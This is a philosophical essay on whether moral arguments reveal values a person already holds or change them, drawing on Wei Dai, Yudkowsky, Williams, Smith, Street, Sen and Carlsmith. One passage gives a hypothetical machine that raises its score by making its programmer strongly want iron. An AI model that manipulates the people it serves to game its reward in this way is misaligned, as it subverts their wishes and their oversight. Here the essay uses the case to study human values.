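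Finding the best option can also be hard when a person's values do not conflict. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) examines how much computation is needed to follow moral theories, and whether machines could do it. Stenseke's first example is a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but revolting together, so you cannot find the best salad by tasting the ingredients one at a time, and 30 ingredients make over a billion possible salads. A charity choosing among 30 projects has the same problem if some of them help or hinder others. Stenseke argues that most of the problems an agent must solve to follow the main moral theories are intractable, especially if the agent has to follow the theory perfectly. The charity's director may therefore know exactly what she cares about and still need someone else to show her a better plan. She can see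 that the plan is better than hers without knowing whether it is the best.

### Whether a moral argument can close a question

Factors and proofs are also final in a way that moral arguments may not be. If you correctly multiply 83 by 97 and get 8,051, no other correct multiplication will give a different product. In *Morality Isn't Logical*, Wei Dai (2012) wrote that every system of logic he knew of has a method for verifying proofs, and that if the system is consistent, a proven conclusion can't also be disproven. He argued that morality has no such method, and that people constantly make moral arguments that others reverse or call into question. We therefore can't rule out that someone reasoning about fairness is moving at random from one conclusion to another.

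One example he had in mind concerns large numbers. Suppose a woman would give £100 to save one stranger but only £1,000 to save a million. A speaker could tell her to multiply. If one stranger is worth £100 to her, a million are worth £100 million, so she should be willing to give away everything she owns. But she could also divide. If a million are worth £1,000 to her, each is worth a tenth of a penny, so £100 is far too much to give for one. The arithmetic is correct in both directions, so checking it does not tell her which of her two reactions to trust.

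Commenters on the post objected that moral arguments can be as valid as any others. For example, if every lie is wrong and this would be a lie, then this would be wrong. Another commenter replied that literary critics can make valid arguments too: authors who depict colonial alienation are post-utopians, Wulky Wilkinsen depicts colonial alienation, so he is a post-utopian. Anyone can verify that these conclusions follow. But a person who thinks it right to lie to a terrorist about nuclear launch codes will give up the rule against lying and keep her view of the case. A defender of moral logic observed in the same discussion that arithmetic has unproved axioms too. Still, people often abandon moral principles because they dislike a consequence, which hardly anyone does with axioms of arithmetic.

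Even the validity of a moral argument can be hard to check if its main term is vague. A commenter illustrated this with a joke proof that every whole number is interesting. If some were not, there would be a smallest uninteresting number, and being the smallest would make it interesting. Each step seems fine, but the proof works only if "interesting" means the same thing throughout, and nobody has defined it. An argument that begins with a fair division of sweets and ends with a fair system of taxation could go wrong in the same way if the meaning of "fair" changed without anyone noticing.

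The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, defended moral reasoning. He replied that logic covers inductive and probabilistic reasoning as well as deductive proof, and that logicians can say how strong such arguments are. He also thought disagreement was weak evidence against an argument, since people deny the facts about evolution and vaccines too. He is right that people's refusal to accept an argument does not show that it is bad. But his first point is a large concession, because a strong inductive argument can become weak when new evidence comes in, whereas a valid deduction stays valid however many premises one adds. If moral arguments are like inductive ones, a person may check one and find it strong, yet something she has not heard could still undermine it.

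Wei Dai was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people judge the world by comparing it to something logical rather than physical. *By Which It May Be Judged* likens this to looking at a heap of two apples and a heap of three and comparing their product to the number 6, which is not a physical object on the table. This claim concerns what moral judgements are about, and it could be true even if nobody could reliably verify them. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Yudkowsky granted that his own moral arguments mostly appeal to reasons he hopes others share and are not derivations from axioms.

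In *Meno*, nobody finds a reason to reconsider the geometrical result about the square on the diagonal, but Socrates comes to doubt a moral argument he makes after the geometry lesson. He argues that virtue must be a kind of wisdom, because virtue is always beneficial, and wisdom is what makes courage, wealth and health beneficial, since they do harm when people use them foolishly. If virtue is wisdom, people can teach it. Meno is convinced, but Socrates then asks whether they were wrong to suppose that virtue is wisdom. Meno protests that it had seemed right just now, and Socrates answers that a sound principle should "stand firm not only just now, but always". He has doubts because a subject that people can teach should have teachers, and he has looked hard for teachers of virtue without finding any.

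Someone who says that an act is wrong *all things considered* claims more than that there is a good argument against it. She claims that every objection to the argument has an answer, that every objection to those answers has an answer, and so on. This is more like saying that White can force a win in a game of chess than like saying that 8,051 has two factors. To verify it, one would have to examine White's reply to each of Black's possible moves, and then to each move after that. If every answer left three objections open, ten rounds would contain 59,049 lines of argument. No rules list the possible moral objections in the way that the rules of chess list the possible moves, so a person who has heard a hundred good answers has evidence that the view can withstand criticism, but not proof.

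People accept many other claims on evidence of this kind. One commenter compared moral reasoning to a less rigorous version of the reasoning that leads computer scientists to believe that P does not equal NP. They have no proof, but decades of failed attempts to find fast methods are good evidence. The comparison helps, but P and NP have exact definitions, so it is clear what a proof would have to establish. When Wei Dai asked what exactly moral reasoning was probabilistic reasoning about, the commenter could not give a short definition.

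### Questioning a rival

A person who cannot verify a claim alone may be able to do so by asking questions. Suppose you are colour-blind and a friend says that two balls, which look identical to you, are different colours. You hold one in each hand behind your back, secretly toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them to her again and ask whether you did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. So 20 correct answers would give you excellent evidence that the colours differ, even though you still could not see the difference. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985.

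A rival can be even more useful. Suppose two accountants disagree about the total of a column of 1,048,576 numbers, and the judge has time for only one addition. She asks both for their subtotal halfway down. If the subtotals match, the dispute must be about the second half; otherwise, it must be about the first. Each question like this halves the part of the column in dispute. After 20 questions, the accountants disagree about a single addition, which the judge can do herself to learn which of them has been honest, provided one has been honest throughout.

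Interaction can even help check claims of the form "every objection has an answer". In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a checker with limited time, who can toss coins and question a much more powerful prover, can verify who has a winning strategy in any of a large class of games with exact rules and not too many moves. So needing to survive a long exchange of objections and replies does not by itself make a moral conclusion impossible to check, but ethics lacks the exact rules that Shamir's result requires.

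Suppose the landlord from earlier hears his tenant and his lawyer argue about late fees. If he asks exactly where they disagree, he may find that they agree about the tenant's circumstances, the cost of late payment and the wrongness of profiting from misfortune. They disagree only about whether a fee that exceeds the cost counts as profiting when the tenant has just lost her job. This is progress, and each of them has had a motive to mention whatever the other left out. But the landlord has to judge the remaining question himself, because he cannot calculate the answer. If he had no view about it beforehand, the questioning has only shown him a gap in his values. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, for similar reasons, that AI systems could debate each other in front of a human judge, so that people could assess answers they could not have produced.

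Rivals also cannot expose an assumption they share. Two Athenians might have questioned each other expertly for days about how Meno should treat the boy without either asking whether Meno should own him.

### What mathematics was like before it had agreed standards

The best reply to Wei Dai came from a commenter who pointed out that mathematics once lacked agreed standards too. The followers of Pythagoras had no rigorous definition of a number and no settled list of permissible operations. They quarrelled over whether irrational numbers existed, and might well have reached different answers depending on how a problem was framed. People could still reason carefully about numbers, though Euclid and others had more work to do. The commenter suggested that people today are in a similar position with morality, belonging to something like rival Pythagorean cults.

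The boy's square fits this reply. Its side is the square root of eight, an irrational number of the kind the Pythagoreans are supposed to have fought over, but he could check its area by counting halves, without any theory of irrational numbers. Ethics may also have parts where people can already check arguments reliably. The mother who realised that Friday films were one more thing to share among her children did not need a definition of fairness to see that she had overlooked the films.

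Wei Dai answered that he had claimed only that nobody yet knows how to do careful moral reasoning and that it might turn out to be impossible. He thought the prospects were better in decision theory. People lack an agreed definition of correct reasoning there too, but they can reasonably expect it to be simple, and that expectation guides the search. Human values may have no simple description. His opponent agreed that numbers are among the simplest things people think about and preferences among the most complicated, and thought this explained why ethics has made slower progress. It also makes it risky to assume that ethics will catch up.

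The opponent asked for an example of a comparably complex subject that had proved impossible to reason about carefully. He argued that theology would not count, because theologians had reasoned quite carefully and their main problem was that the things they reasoned about did not exist. Wei Dai suggested the question of which infinite sets really exist. This is an odd example for his side, because mathematicians have proved many theorems about sets without answering that question. They state which axioms they are using and leave open whether the axioms are true. A woman deciding whether to give away her savings cannot likewise leave open whether a million strangers matter to her a million times as much as one.

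## Whether an agent's values include what it would accept after hearing the arguments

The woman with the savings may be unable to say today how much a million strangers matter to her, but there may still be a fact about how much they would matter if she knew more and had longer to think. Some philosophers accept idealising subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for an agent if, and because, the agent would value it after a specified improvement in knowledge or reasoning. The values an agent would have after that improvement are called idealised values.

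An idealising subjectivist thinks that strangers' welfare is valuable for a woman *because* she would care about it if she were better informed. Someone who thinks that strangers matter however anyone feels could agree that she would care, but not that this is why they matter. If she were better informed, she would also know that Lima is the capital of Peru, but her belief wouldn't be what makes it the capital.

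This seems to supply the reason that the third premise of the defender's argument lacked for thinking that an agent's values include what good arguments show, but it leaves a gap. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes someone who would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no desire to try it. Eating some might well be good for him, but few people would say that he already values pineapple. What a better-informed version of him would like may determine what is good for him without showing that he valued it all along. Showing that would require a closer link between what he cares about now and what he would care about if he were better informed.

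### What the improved agent knows and does

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows and can vividly imagine all the non-moral facts, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. But the observer is not an improved version of any particular person, so the woman might learn nothing about herself from finding out that it would approve of her giving her savings away.

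Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) starts from a person's own desires and calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. A man who grew up poor and still can't bear to spend money might lose that aversion after picturing his bank balance often enough. Brandt wanted only the facts to change desires, so he excluded evaluative language and the influence of anyone's prestige. A person who has gone through this process has faced all the relevant facts without hearing a moral argument, which makes Brandt's account awkward support for the view that moral arguments reveal values.

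Bernard Williams gave reasoning a larger role. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1981) and later work, he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if a "sound deliberative route" leads to it from motivations he already has. A man who wants gin and mistakes petrol for it has no reason to drink the petrol. For Williams, deliberation includes more than correcting mistakes and finding means. Someone who wants an entertaining evening still has to decide what would be entertaining, and vividly imagining an option can create a desire or destroy one. This is much closer to what happens in moral argument, but it can do more than reveal existing values. If a woman who wanted entertainment settles on the opera, she has made her original wish more specific, because it did not already include the opera. Williams accepted that there is no sharp limit to what deliberation can reach, and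 so there is often no definite answer to what a person has reason to do.

Peter Railton's 1986 articles treat the improved self as an adviser. His traveller Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, which is clear liquids. Asking what the fully informed Lonnie would want for himself would be less useful, since his situation would be different. Michael Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, makes a similar point about a man who can resist a chocolate only by pinching himself. The man's ideal self eats an apple without a struggle, but would advise him to have the chocolate if the pinching hurt too much.

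In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that value depends on desire should care about improved desires rather than actual ones. People put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If whatever the watch showed were the correct time, the new battery would be pointless. Similarly, Enoch argued, improving the agent makes sense if she is trying to detect values that exist independently of her, but idealising subjectivists deny that there are such values.

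Sobel replies that the improvement has another purpose, which is to let people respond to what their options are really like. Someone who wants to know which ice cream he likes best might rinse his mouth between flavours and vary the order. He does this so that his preference responds to the ice cream and not to leftover toothpaste, rather than to detect which flavour is best independently of his tastes. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get answers they already wanted, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

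This is a good reason to improve Lonnie's information, but a weaker reason to include moral arguments. Giovanni's three judgements might still conflict even if he knew exactly how the suit would feel and what would happen to the distant child, so trying the options more carefully would not necessarily resolve the conflict.

### Smith's demand for agreement

Smith's earlier book *The Moral Problem* (1994) addressed conflicts like Giovanni's. His improved agent is fully informed, and her basic desires are suitably general and fit together as well as possible. But a person could consistently care about nothing except collecting bricks. Smith wanted moral reasons to apply to everyone, so he added that something is desirable only if every possible ideal reasoner would want it. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, since there could have been people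 who wanted something else.

Smith thought ideal reasoners would agree because argument would change their beliefs about what is desirable, and coherent people's desires follow such beliefs. He hoped for more agreement as religion lost influence and people got better at critical thinking. If ideal reasoners would agree, an argument could show an agent what she and everyone else would want if they were fully rational.

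Smith now considers this argument a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's premises and reject them for reasons that seem good to them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good they produce. Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who judges them by principles that people could justify to one another. Smith cannot decide which of them reasons better by asking whose premises lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because he was relying on the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish that there are facts about what is desirable. In 1994 he had blamed failures to agree on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he could not identify either fault without assuming which conclusions were right.

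Smith's replacement starts from what an agent is. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. A parasite lives off a host, so a parasite that gets plenty of nourishment from its host is good *as a parasite*. An agent forms beliefs about how to get what it wants and acts on them. Smith argues that the best agent does what it has most reason to do and would still do so if circumstances changed.

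An agent can lose that kind of reliability if its present desires lead it to wreck its later plans, or if other agents get in its way. It would be fragile if it relied on its desires happening to stay in harmony over time, or on other agents happening to want compatible things or being weak enough to dominate. Smith concludes that ideal agents want everybody to be able to learn and to satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anybody who is doing so, unless that person is interfering with others. He thinks that all agents therefore have reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever else they care about. Their other reasons depend on their own desires. In 1994 he worried that such desires were arbitrary, but he now thinks their arbitrariness is what allows people to choose how to live.

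The new argument gives very little guidance about how to weigh helping strangers against pursuing one's own projects, and Smith expects people to need social rules to settle much of this. He also postpones arguing that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one. Even if he is right, the argument does not support the claim that moral arguments reveal values. Consider a man who has never cared about strangers. On Smith's new view, the man has a reason to help them because he is an agent, not because of anything he already cares about. Explaining this to him would show him a standard he fails to meet. He might come to care about it, or he might be content to remain a fragile agent who has been lucky so far.

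### A fixed question that nobody can write down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, treats moral arguments themselves as part of what a person values. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he describes a simple planning machine that saves children's lives. It starts from outcomes in which a child lives and works backwards to actions that would lead to them. If flipping a switch would stop a train, pulling a string would flip the switch, and pressing a button would pull the string, the machine presses the button. For this machine, one could replace "should" with "leads to a child living".

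Yudkowsky describes a human being's values as an enormous computation, meaning a procedure that takes in a situation and produces a verdict. The verdict depends on whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, and many other things. The procedure also includes "those moral arguments, those justifications, that would sway me if I heard them". A person's present values then approximate the ones she would have after hearing all the arguments, so far as there is a coherent answer to what those would be. Nobody can write down the whole procedure, and nobody has time to search through every argument that might sway them.

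He compares rightness to a remainder in arithmetic. A creature that cannot count might still see at a glance how many things would be left over if someone sorted a group into fives. A group of seventeen would look "two-ish" to it, and it would be mistaken if it called the group "three-ish", even though the objects carry no labels. Moral judgements can likewise be true or false even though they depend on a procedure in people's heads.

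The procedure is also supposed to be fixed. Yudkowsky argues that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them would still be wrong, because by "right" he means the procedure he uses now, not the one he would use after the pill.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* by comparing two calculators. When someone presses 2 + 3, an ordinary calculator works out the sum of 2 and 3. The other calculator works out what it will itself display, so it is right whether it displays 5 or 11. Yudkowsky thinks that people resemble the ordinary calculator. They ask what will keep their friends from harm or let everyone have more fun, and reaching a decision doesn't in itself make them right.

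He worried about machines built to give people what they want. Suppose a machine earns 20 points for producing 20 of something its programmer wants weakly, and 60 points for producing 30 of something the programmer wants strongly. If the first thing is scarce, the machine can score higher by making the programmer strongly want iron atoms and then producing plenty of iron. Few people would welcome this, which suggests that they care about more than having their desires satisfied.

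A commenter objected that people do sometimes make their own desires easier to satisfy. Ascetics learn to want little, and many people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another commenter answered that such people change only their instrumental values. That is plausible for the juice drinkers, who presumably wanted to be healthy already. It is true of an ascetic only if he wanted something like peace of mind before he gave up his other desires.

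Ord then asked where a person's fixed question comes from, and whether it has to be tied to a particular time. If a woman's moral views change at forty, did she mean something different by "should" at thirty, or was she wrong at one of those ages? Yudkowsky's post suggests that she could have been wrong. He accepts that arguments can change people's terminal values, even as much as the rejection of slavery did, and can also change what they count as a moral argument. He claims only that these changes develop from a particular starting point. The pill is different because nothing in her starting point makes a pill count as an argument.

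### Being moved to agree and being moved to act

A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* asked what it means for an argument to "sway" someone. If it means she would act on the argument, then morality is what she would want after thinking everything through. If it means only that she would agree the act is moral, whether or not she felt moved to do it, we still have to explain what she would be agreeing to.

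Yudkowsky replied that people need a separate word for the values that concern other people and that they expect others to share, since other considerations sometimes outweigh those values when a person decides what to do. This accounts for someone whom an argument has made keener to visit her aunt in hospital, but who still wants to stay at home more. Someone who agrees that she ought to give a kidney to a stranger but feels no inclination to do so is a harder case, which the distinction doesn't explain, because the argument has given her a belief about morality without yet revealing a value.

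Smith argued in 1994 that it is incoherent to believe that something is desirable without desiring it, so a coherent woman who accepted the argument for donating a kidney would come to want to donate one. But she could also become coherent by deciding that the argument was wrong. If she does come to want to donate, she may be acquiring a desire to match her new belief, so we would need more evidence to show that she already had the desire.

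### Whether Bob and Sally disagree

The philosopher Richard Chappell thought Yudkowsky's theory made moral disagreement impossible. Bob says abortion is wrong, and Sally says it isn't. If Bob's word "wrong" refers to Bob's procedure, what he says is true as long as that procedure prohibits abortion, and Sally need not dispute that it does. Yet they plainly disagree, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was describing something other than morality.

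Yudkowsky answered in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that Sally may well dispute it, because Bob can be wrong about what his own procedure prohibits. A short description can have consequences that its owner would never guess. For example, one Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with six states and two symbols writes more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops, yet someone could copy its instructions onto a postcard without knowing what they do.

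Bob could be mistaken in several ways. He may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel. He may have settled on a rule about which beings count as persons while confused about consciousness, and would choose a different rule if he understood it better. Yudkowsky thinks people make this second kind of mistake because they haven't considered moral arguments that are "valid but hard to find in the search space". Bob's Christian upbringing may also influence him more than he realises, though he no longer thinks it should. Or he may believe that God's word determines what is right, and hold many other moral views only because of that belief.

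These possibilities differ in how well they support the claim that arguments reveal values. Correcting a false belief about fetuses is like telling the father that the railway line has closed. If Bob's upbringing distorts his judgement, he already has a standard that excludes its influence, and an argument can show him that he is violating it. Here it is natural to say that the argument reveals a value he already has. Personhood is a harder case, because Bob's new rule may be what he was trying to express all along, or he may have had no settled view until the better account of consciousness gave him one. Yudkowsky notes that he and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about how far to trust Bob's account of his own morals.

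Even if Bob can be wrong about his own morality, he and Sally need something in common to disagree about. Yudkowsky thinks they assume their procedures are similar enough to give the same answer about abortion, in which case at least one of them has made a mistake. The assumption could be false. A machine whose only goal is paperclips and one whose only goal is pencils do different things without disagreeing about anything. But Yudkowsky thinks people should be very slow to say this of one another, because humans share an evolved psychology. If three people find a pie, for example, the idea of taking a third each will occur to all of them.

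Sharing a pie is an unusually easy case, and whether that similarity extends to abortion is an empirical question. Chappell has also maintained that two people could know everything and still disagree about fundamental values. On Yudkowsky's theory, two such people would turn out to mean different things by "right", so they wouldn't really be disagreeing. This is a serious objection to the theory as an account of what "right" means, but a weaker one to the claim that arguments reveal values an agent already has. If Bob's and Sally's procedures differ, good arguments might reveal one set of values to Bob and another to Sally.

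### Three versions of the claim

"Your values include what arguments would lead you to accept" can mean at least three things, which commit one to very different amounts:

- The narrow version: an agent's values include whatever follows from the principles she already accepts.
- The broad version: they also include whatever new arguments would lead her to accept, judged by the standards she now uses to assess arguments.
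- The open-ended version: they also include whatever she would accept after arguments had changed those standards.

Suppose a teacher, Nadia, believes that worse offences deserve harsher punishments. She gives an hour's detention for lateness and ten minutes for bullying, although she thinks bullying is much worse. A colleague points out the inconsistency, and she swaps the two punishments. On the narrow version, her values already included the conclusion that bullying deserves the longer detention.

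The colleague then describes two boys who were late on the same morning. One overslept after a party. The other had to take his sister to nursery because their mother was ill. Nadia's principle concerns how bad the offence is, and she has never considered whether it matters that a pupil could not avoid it. But she compares the boys and decides that only the first deserves a detention. She has accepted a conclusion that did not follow from her principle, and she reached it by her usual method of testing rules against cases.

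Later, someone persuades Nadia that her reactions to cases are left over from her upbringing and that she should stop treating them as evidence. Then she hears an argument that a punishment can be justified only by its effects. On that view, a school could punish an innocent pupil if everyone thought him guilty and the example deterred the others. A year ago, she would have said that this refuted the argument, but now she accepts it. Her values included this conclusion all along only if the open-ended version is true.

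The narrow version is the safest because it requires no predictions about how Nadia would react. She only has to accept some principles and be committed to what follows from them. Even this may not hold, since she might give up her principle about punishment on learning what it implies, and Giovanni's principles imply contradictory conclusions. But when an agent has consistent principles and keeps them, there is a clear sense in which its values already included the conclusion. The narrow version is also the weakest, because it doesn't cover the case of the boy with the sister or most serious moral disputes, in which people disagree about the principles themselves.

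The broad version requires that there be a fact about what Nadia would accept, and that this fact reflect something she already cared about. If she has never scolded a pupil with a stammer for answering slowly, she was probably already sensitive to what pupils can help, and her colleague revealed that sensitivity. If there is no such sign, he may have completed her values instead. The broad version also requires that she reach the same result whatever order she hears the arguments in. In *Morality Isn't Logical*, Wei Dai made this a minimum requirement for careful moral reasoning, along with not being swayed by one's mood.

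The open-ended version requires Nadia's later standards to have authority over her earlier ones. Each step may have been legitimate by the standards she held when she took it. But suppose a chess club lets two-thirds of its members change any rule, including that one, and over thirty years a series of proper votes turns it into a wine society with a president for life. The founders' rules permitted this, but it would be strange to say they had founded a wine society, especially since the same rules could have led to a choir.

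Nadia used to care that schools should not punish the innocent, and the arguments overrode this concern. In the ordinary sense, they changed her values. If we say instead that, at a deeper level, she had always valued following good arguments wherever they led, and that this makes every conclusion she reaches part of what she valued all along, then no argument she counts as good could ever change her values, however much it altered what she cares about. The claim that good arguments only reveal values would then be true by definition, and Nadia would begin to resemble the calculator that is right whatever it displays. Yudkowsky explicitly allows arguments to change what people count as an argument, so he accepts something like the open-ended version. He can still exclude pills and plain mistakes in reasoning, but it is harder to see how he could exclude a long series of arguments that each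 seemed good to Nadia at the time but led to a conclusion she would once have found appalling.

### Moral truth outside the agent and within it

Moral realists, as the term is used here, think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone values or would value. Williams discussed a man who treats his wife badly and sees nothing wrong with it. Williams thought the man has no reason to treat her better unless sound deliberation from his own motivations would lead him to, although people can still call him cruel or selfish. A realist can say that the man has had an excellent reason all along and has failed to see it. On this view, an argument that convinces him reveals a truth, and it may also give him a value he never had.

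Realists can therefore admit that moral arguments change people's values and still distinguish arguing from manipulating. Foot had asked how the two could differ if a reason is merely a remark that changes someone's attitude. On the realist view, a good argument changes the husband's attitude by showing him something true, whereas captivity might change a hostage's attitude whether or not the captors had a just cause. The persuaded husband can say that he was wrong, but he should not say that he had valued kindness all along.

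Realists have to explain how people find out about such truths. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues that evolution makes this difficult. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people tend to value. If it did so without regard to independent moral truths, people's values would match those truths only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could say instead that grasping these truths helped our ancestors survive, but this would have to be a better explanation than the obvious one, that creatures who cared for their children left more descendants. Some realists reply that survival is usually good, so a process that favours survival would push people's values in roughly the right direction. Street objects that this assumes some of the moral knowledge in question.

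Street defended a form of constructivism in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008). She argued that a judgement about what an agent has reason to do is true if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. The judgement's truth depends on what follows from that standpoint together with the facts, which may differ from what the agent would come to accept. Suppose Nadia dislikes her colleague so much that she would never admit he was right about the detentions. An idealising subjectivist has to specify an improvement that would remove the dislike. Street can say that, given Nadia's own judgements about lateness and bullying, her detentions are wrong.

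This theory supports the third premise more directly than the others do, because it makes the truth about Nadia's reasons depend on commitments she already has. It also means that there may be nothing to reveal to the cruel husband. If his judgements are consistent and none of them counts against cruelty, Street accepts that he has no reason to stop, though she doubts that many real people are like this. When a person's judgements conflict, she thinks his reasons depend on which judgements are most deeply his. That is a matter of how strongly he holds them and how central they are to the rest of his views. There might be no answer for Giovanni, who may hold one judgement most strongly and rely most on another.

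## How to tell a discovered value from a changed one

Ruth buys a vase from a neighbour for £5. She recognises the maker's mark and he doesn't. She accepts that nobody should take advantage of another person's ignorance, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that this principle covers a buyer who happens to know about pottery. Paying him a fair price would be worth 10 to her if the principle applies and nothing if it doesn't, and it would cost her 3 either way. The expected value of paying is therefore 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1, so she keeps her money.

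A friend then asks Ruth what she would think of a surveyor who bought a farm without telling the farmer about the oil under it. Ruth would think he was a crook, and she can find no relevant difference between his case and hers. She now thinks it 90% likely that her principle covers the vase. The expected value of paying has risen to 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6, so she goes to pay her neighbour. Her preference between the two acts has reversed, as it would have at any probability above 30%, but she cares about exploitation and money exactly as much as before.

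This case is clear only because the example assumes a fixed value existed beforehand. Ruth already gave a weight of 10 to not exploiting people, it was already settled whether her principle covered the vase, and the conversation changed only her estimate. Suppose instead that her estimate stayed at 20%, but her friend's disgust at the surveyor made her care four and a half times as much about exploitation. Then paying is worth 0.2 × 45 − 3, which is also 6. She would knock on the same door with the same conviction, and both she and her neighbour might be unable to tell whether her estimate or her value had changed.

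If Ruth were like Carlsmith's robot, whose aim is written in a slot, somebody could check whether the 10 in the slot had become a 45. Evidence about people has to be less direct. Philosophers and others have proposed several tests that might help, though not all for this purpose.

### Judgements that depend on facts

The economist Amartya Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, called a person's value judgement "basic" if no conceivable change in his factual beliefs would make him revise it, and "non-basic" otherwise. The philosopher Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, retells Sen's example of a man who thinks that a rise in national income means a better economic situation. The man's judgement is non-basic if he would drop it in a case where the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. A person who would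 not think killing a human being justifiable under any factual circumstances holds a basic judgement.

Sen argued that people who disagree about ends can often make progress by checking facts. He was answering writers such as Lionel Robbins, who thought that in such disagreements "it is a case of thy blood or mine". An official may oppose a rapid increase in the money supply because he thinks it causes inflation. If it doesn't, he has a reason to reconsider. He may also oppose inflation itself, but that could depend on another factual belief, and so on until he reaches a basic value.

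If a person gives up a non-basic judgement because an argument corrected a factual belief, that is some sign that the underlying values are intact, but not a reliable one. The official's values do seem to be intact. But suppose a man grew up admiring his father's honesty, came to keep promises for their own sake, and stops caring about them when he learns that his father was a swindler. His judgement was non-basic by Sen's definition, because a fact made him revise it. Yet he had never kept promises *in order to* resemble his father, so he lost a terminal value. Sen's definition does not distinguish a fact that gives someone a reason to revise a judgement from one that only causes them to lose a value, though his reply to Robbins doesn't need it to.

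No one can confirm that a judgement is basic, either. As Sen pointed out, nobody has considered every conceivable circumstance, so a person's assurance that he would never change his mind isn't conclusive. Imaginary cases can show that a judgement is non-basic but never that it is basic, because someone who has kept it through fifty cases might abandon it at the next. The distinction is also little help with Ruth, who learned no new facts, since the surveyor was imaginary.

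### Approval before and after

Another approach is to ask the person whether she is glad to have changed. Ruth is, but so are many people whose minds others have tampered with. Carlsmith observes that someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also get you to call it "seeing the light". If you cared only about paperclips, you would approve of whatever made you start making them.

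Disapproving of a value does not prove that it is new, either. A father might realise, after patient questions from his wife, that for years he has cared more about his career than about his children. He is ashamed and wants to be different. Her questions revealed a value he already had, even though he does not endorse it.

It seems better to ask whether the person, before hearing the argument, approved of being persuaded in that way, so that the new values aren't used to judge themselves. Ruth has always thought it sensible to test principles against imaginary cases, which is all her friend did. But people can also have poor judgement about methods. Carlsmith imagines people who are happy to be reprogrammed by looking at a pattern of whirling pixels, and others who prefer to lock in their beliefs early and never reconsider them. The test can also miss a discovery. A man who thinks he should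 take moral instruction only from his pastor may hear from a stranger on a train that he is breaking his own rule against gossip. He disapproves of learning from strangers, but the stranger has only pointed out what his rule requires.

It is also unclear why a person's views about methods should overrule everything else she cares about. One of Carlsmith's characters, Harriet, wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes that she didn't. Most of us side with the wish, but it is also a desire, and being about another desire doesn't obviously give it authority. People sometimes let what they care about overrule their methods instead. If a woman finds that her usual way of weighing principles against intuitions would make her give up something she cherishes, she may conclude that she is weighing them wrongly.

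### Whether the content made the difference

Carlsmith credits Carl Shulman with another suggestion, that a process of persuasion is more suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. A fiery orator who can convince a crowd of anything is a dubious influence, for example. Ruth's friend could not have persuaded her with just any story. If the imaginary surveyor had told the farmer about the oil and paid a price that reflected it, Ruth would have thought no worse of him and kept her £5 bargain.

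Carlsmith notes that the usual reason for distrusting the orator is that his success is little evidence that what he says is true. Someone who denies that there are independent truths about value cannot give that reason. But they can still ask whether an argument revealed a value the listener already had, because there is a fact about what she cared about beforehand. If the orator could have persuaded her of the opposite, her new belief is no evidence about her earlier values.

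The test still excludes too many values. People become attached to their home towns and families, and would have loved different ones if they had grown up elsewhere. A man of fifty values his sister even though he would have loved any sister. If she falls ill and a friend persuades him that he has been neglecting her, the friend reveals a value that he has had since childhood, however he came by it. The test has to apply to the friend's argument, not to the whole history of the attachment.

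A message can replace what someone cares about even when its effect depends entirely on its content. Flattery aimed at one man's particular vanity, for example, would not work with other words. Testing for content-dependence can therefore rule out some changes that look like discoveries, but passing the test does not show that a value was discovered.

### Whether she would have wanted to listen

The remaining test is whether the person would have wanted to hear the argument, given what she valued beforehand. There is a mathematical reason to take it seriously. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Before receiving any information, the agent can do no better than choose the act *a* with the highest expected utility, E[U(*a*)]. If she first learns which of several results *x* is true,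 she can choose the best act for each result. Good's theorem is that

Σₓ P(*x*) · maxₐ E[U(*a*) | *x*] ≥ maxₐ E[U(*a*)].

Whatever the result, she can still choose the act she would have chosen without knowing it. The best act given that result is therefore at least as good as that one, and this remains true when we average over the possible results. So she cannot expect to do worse by learning the result, though she may be unlucky and learn something misleading.

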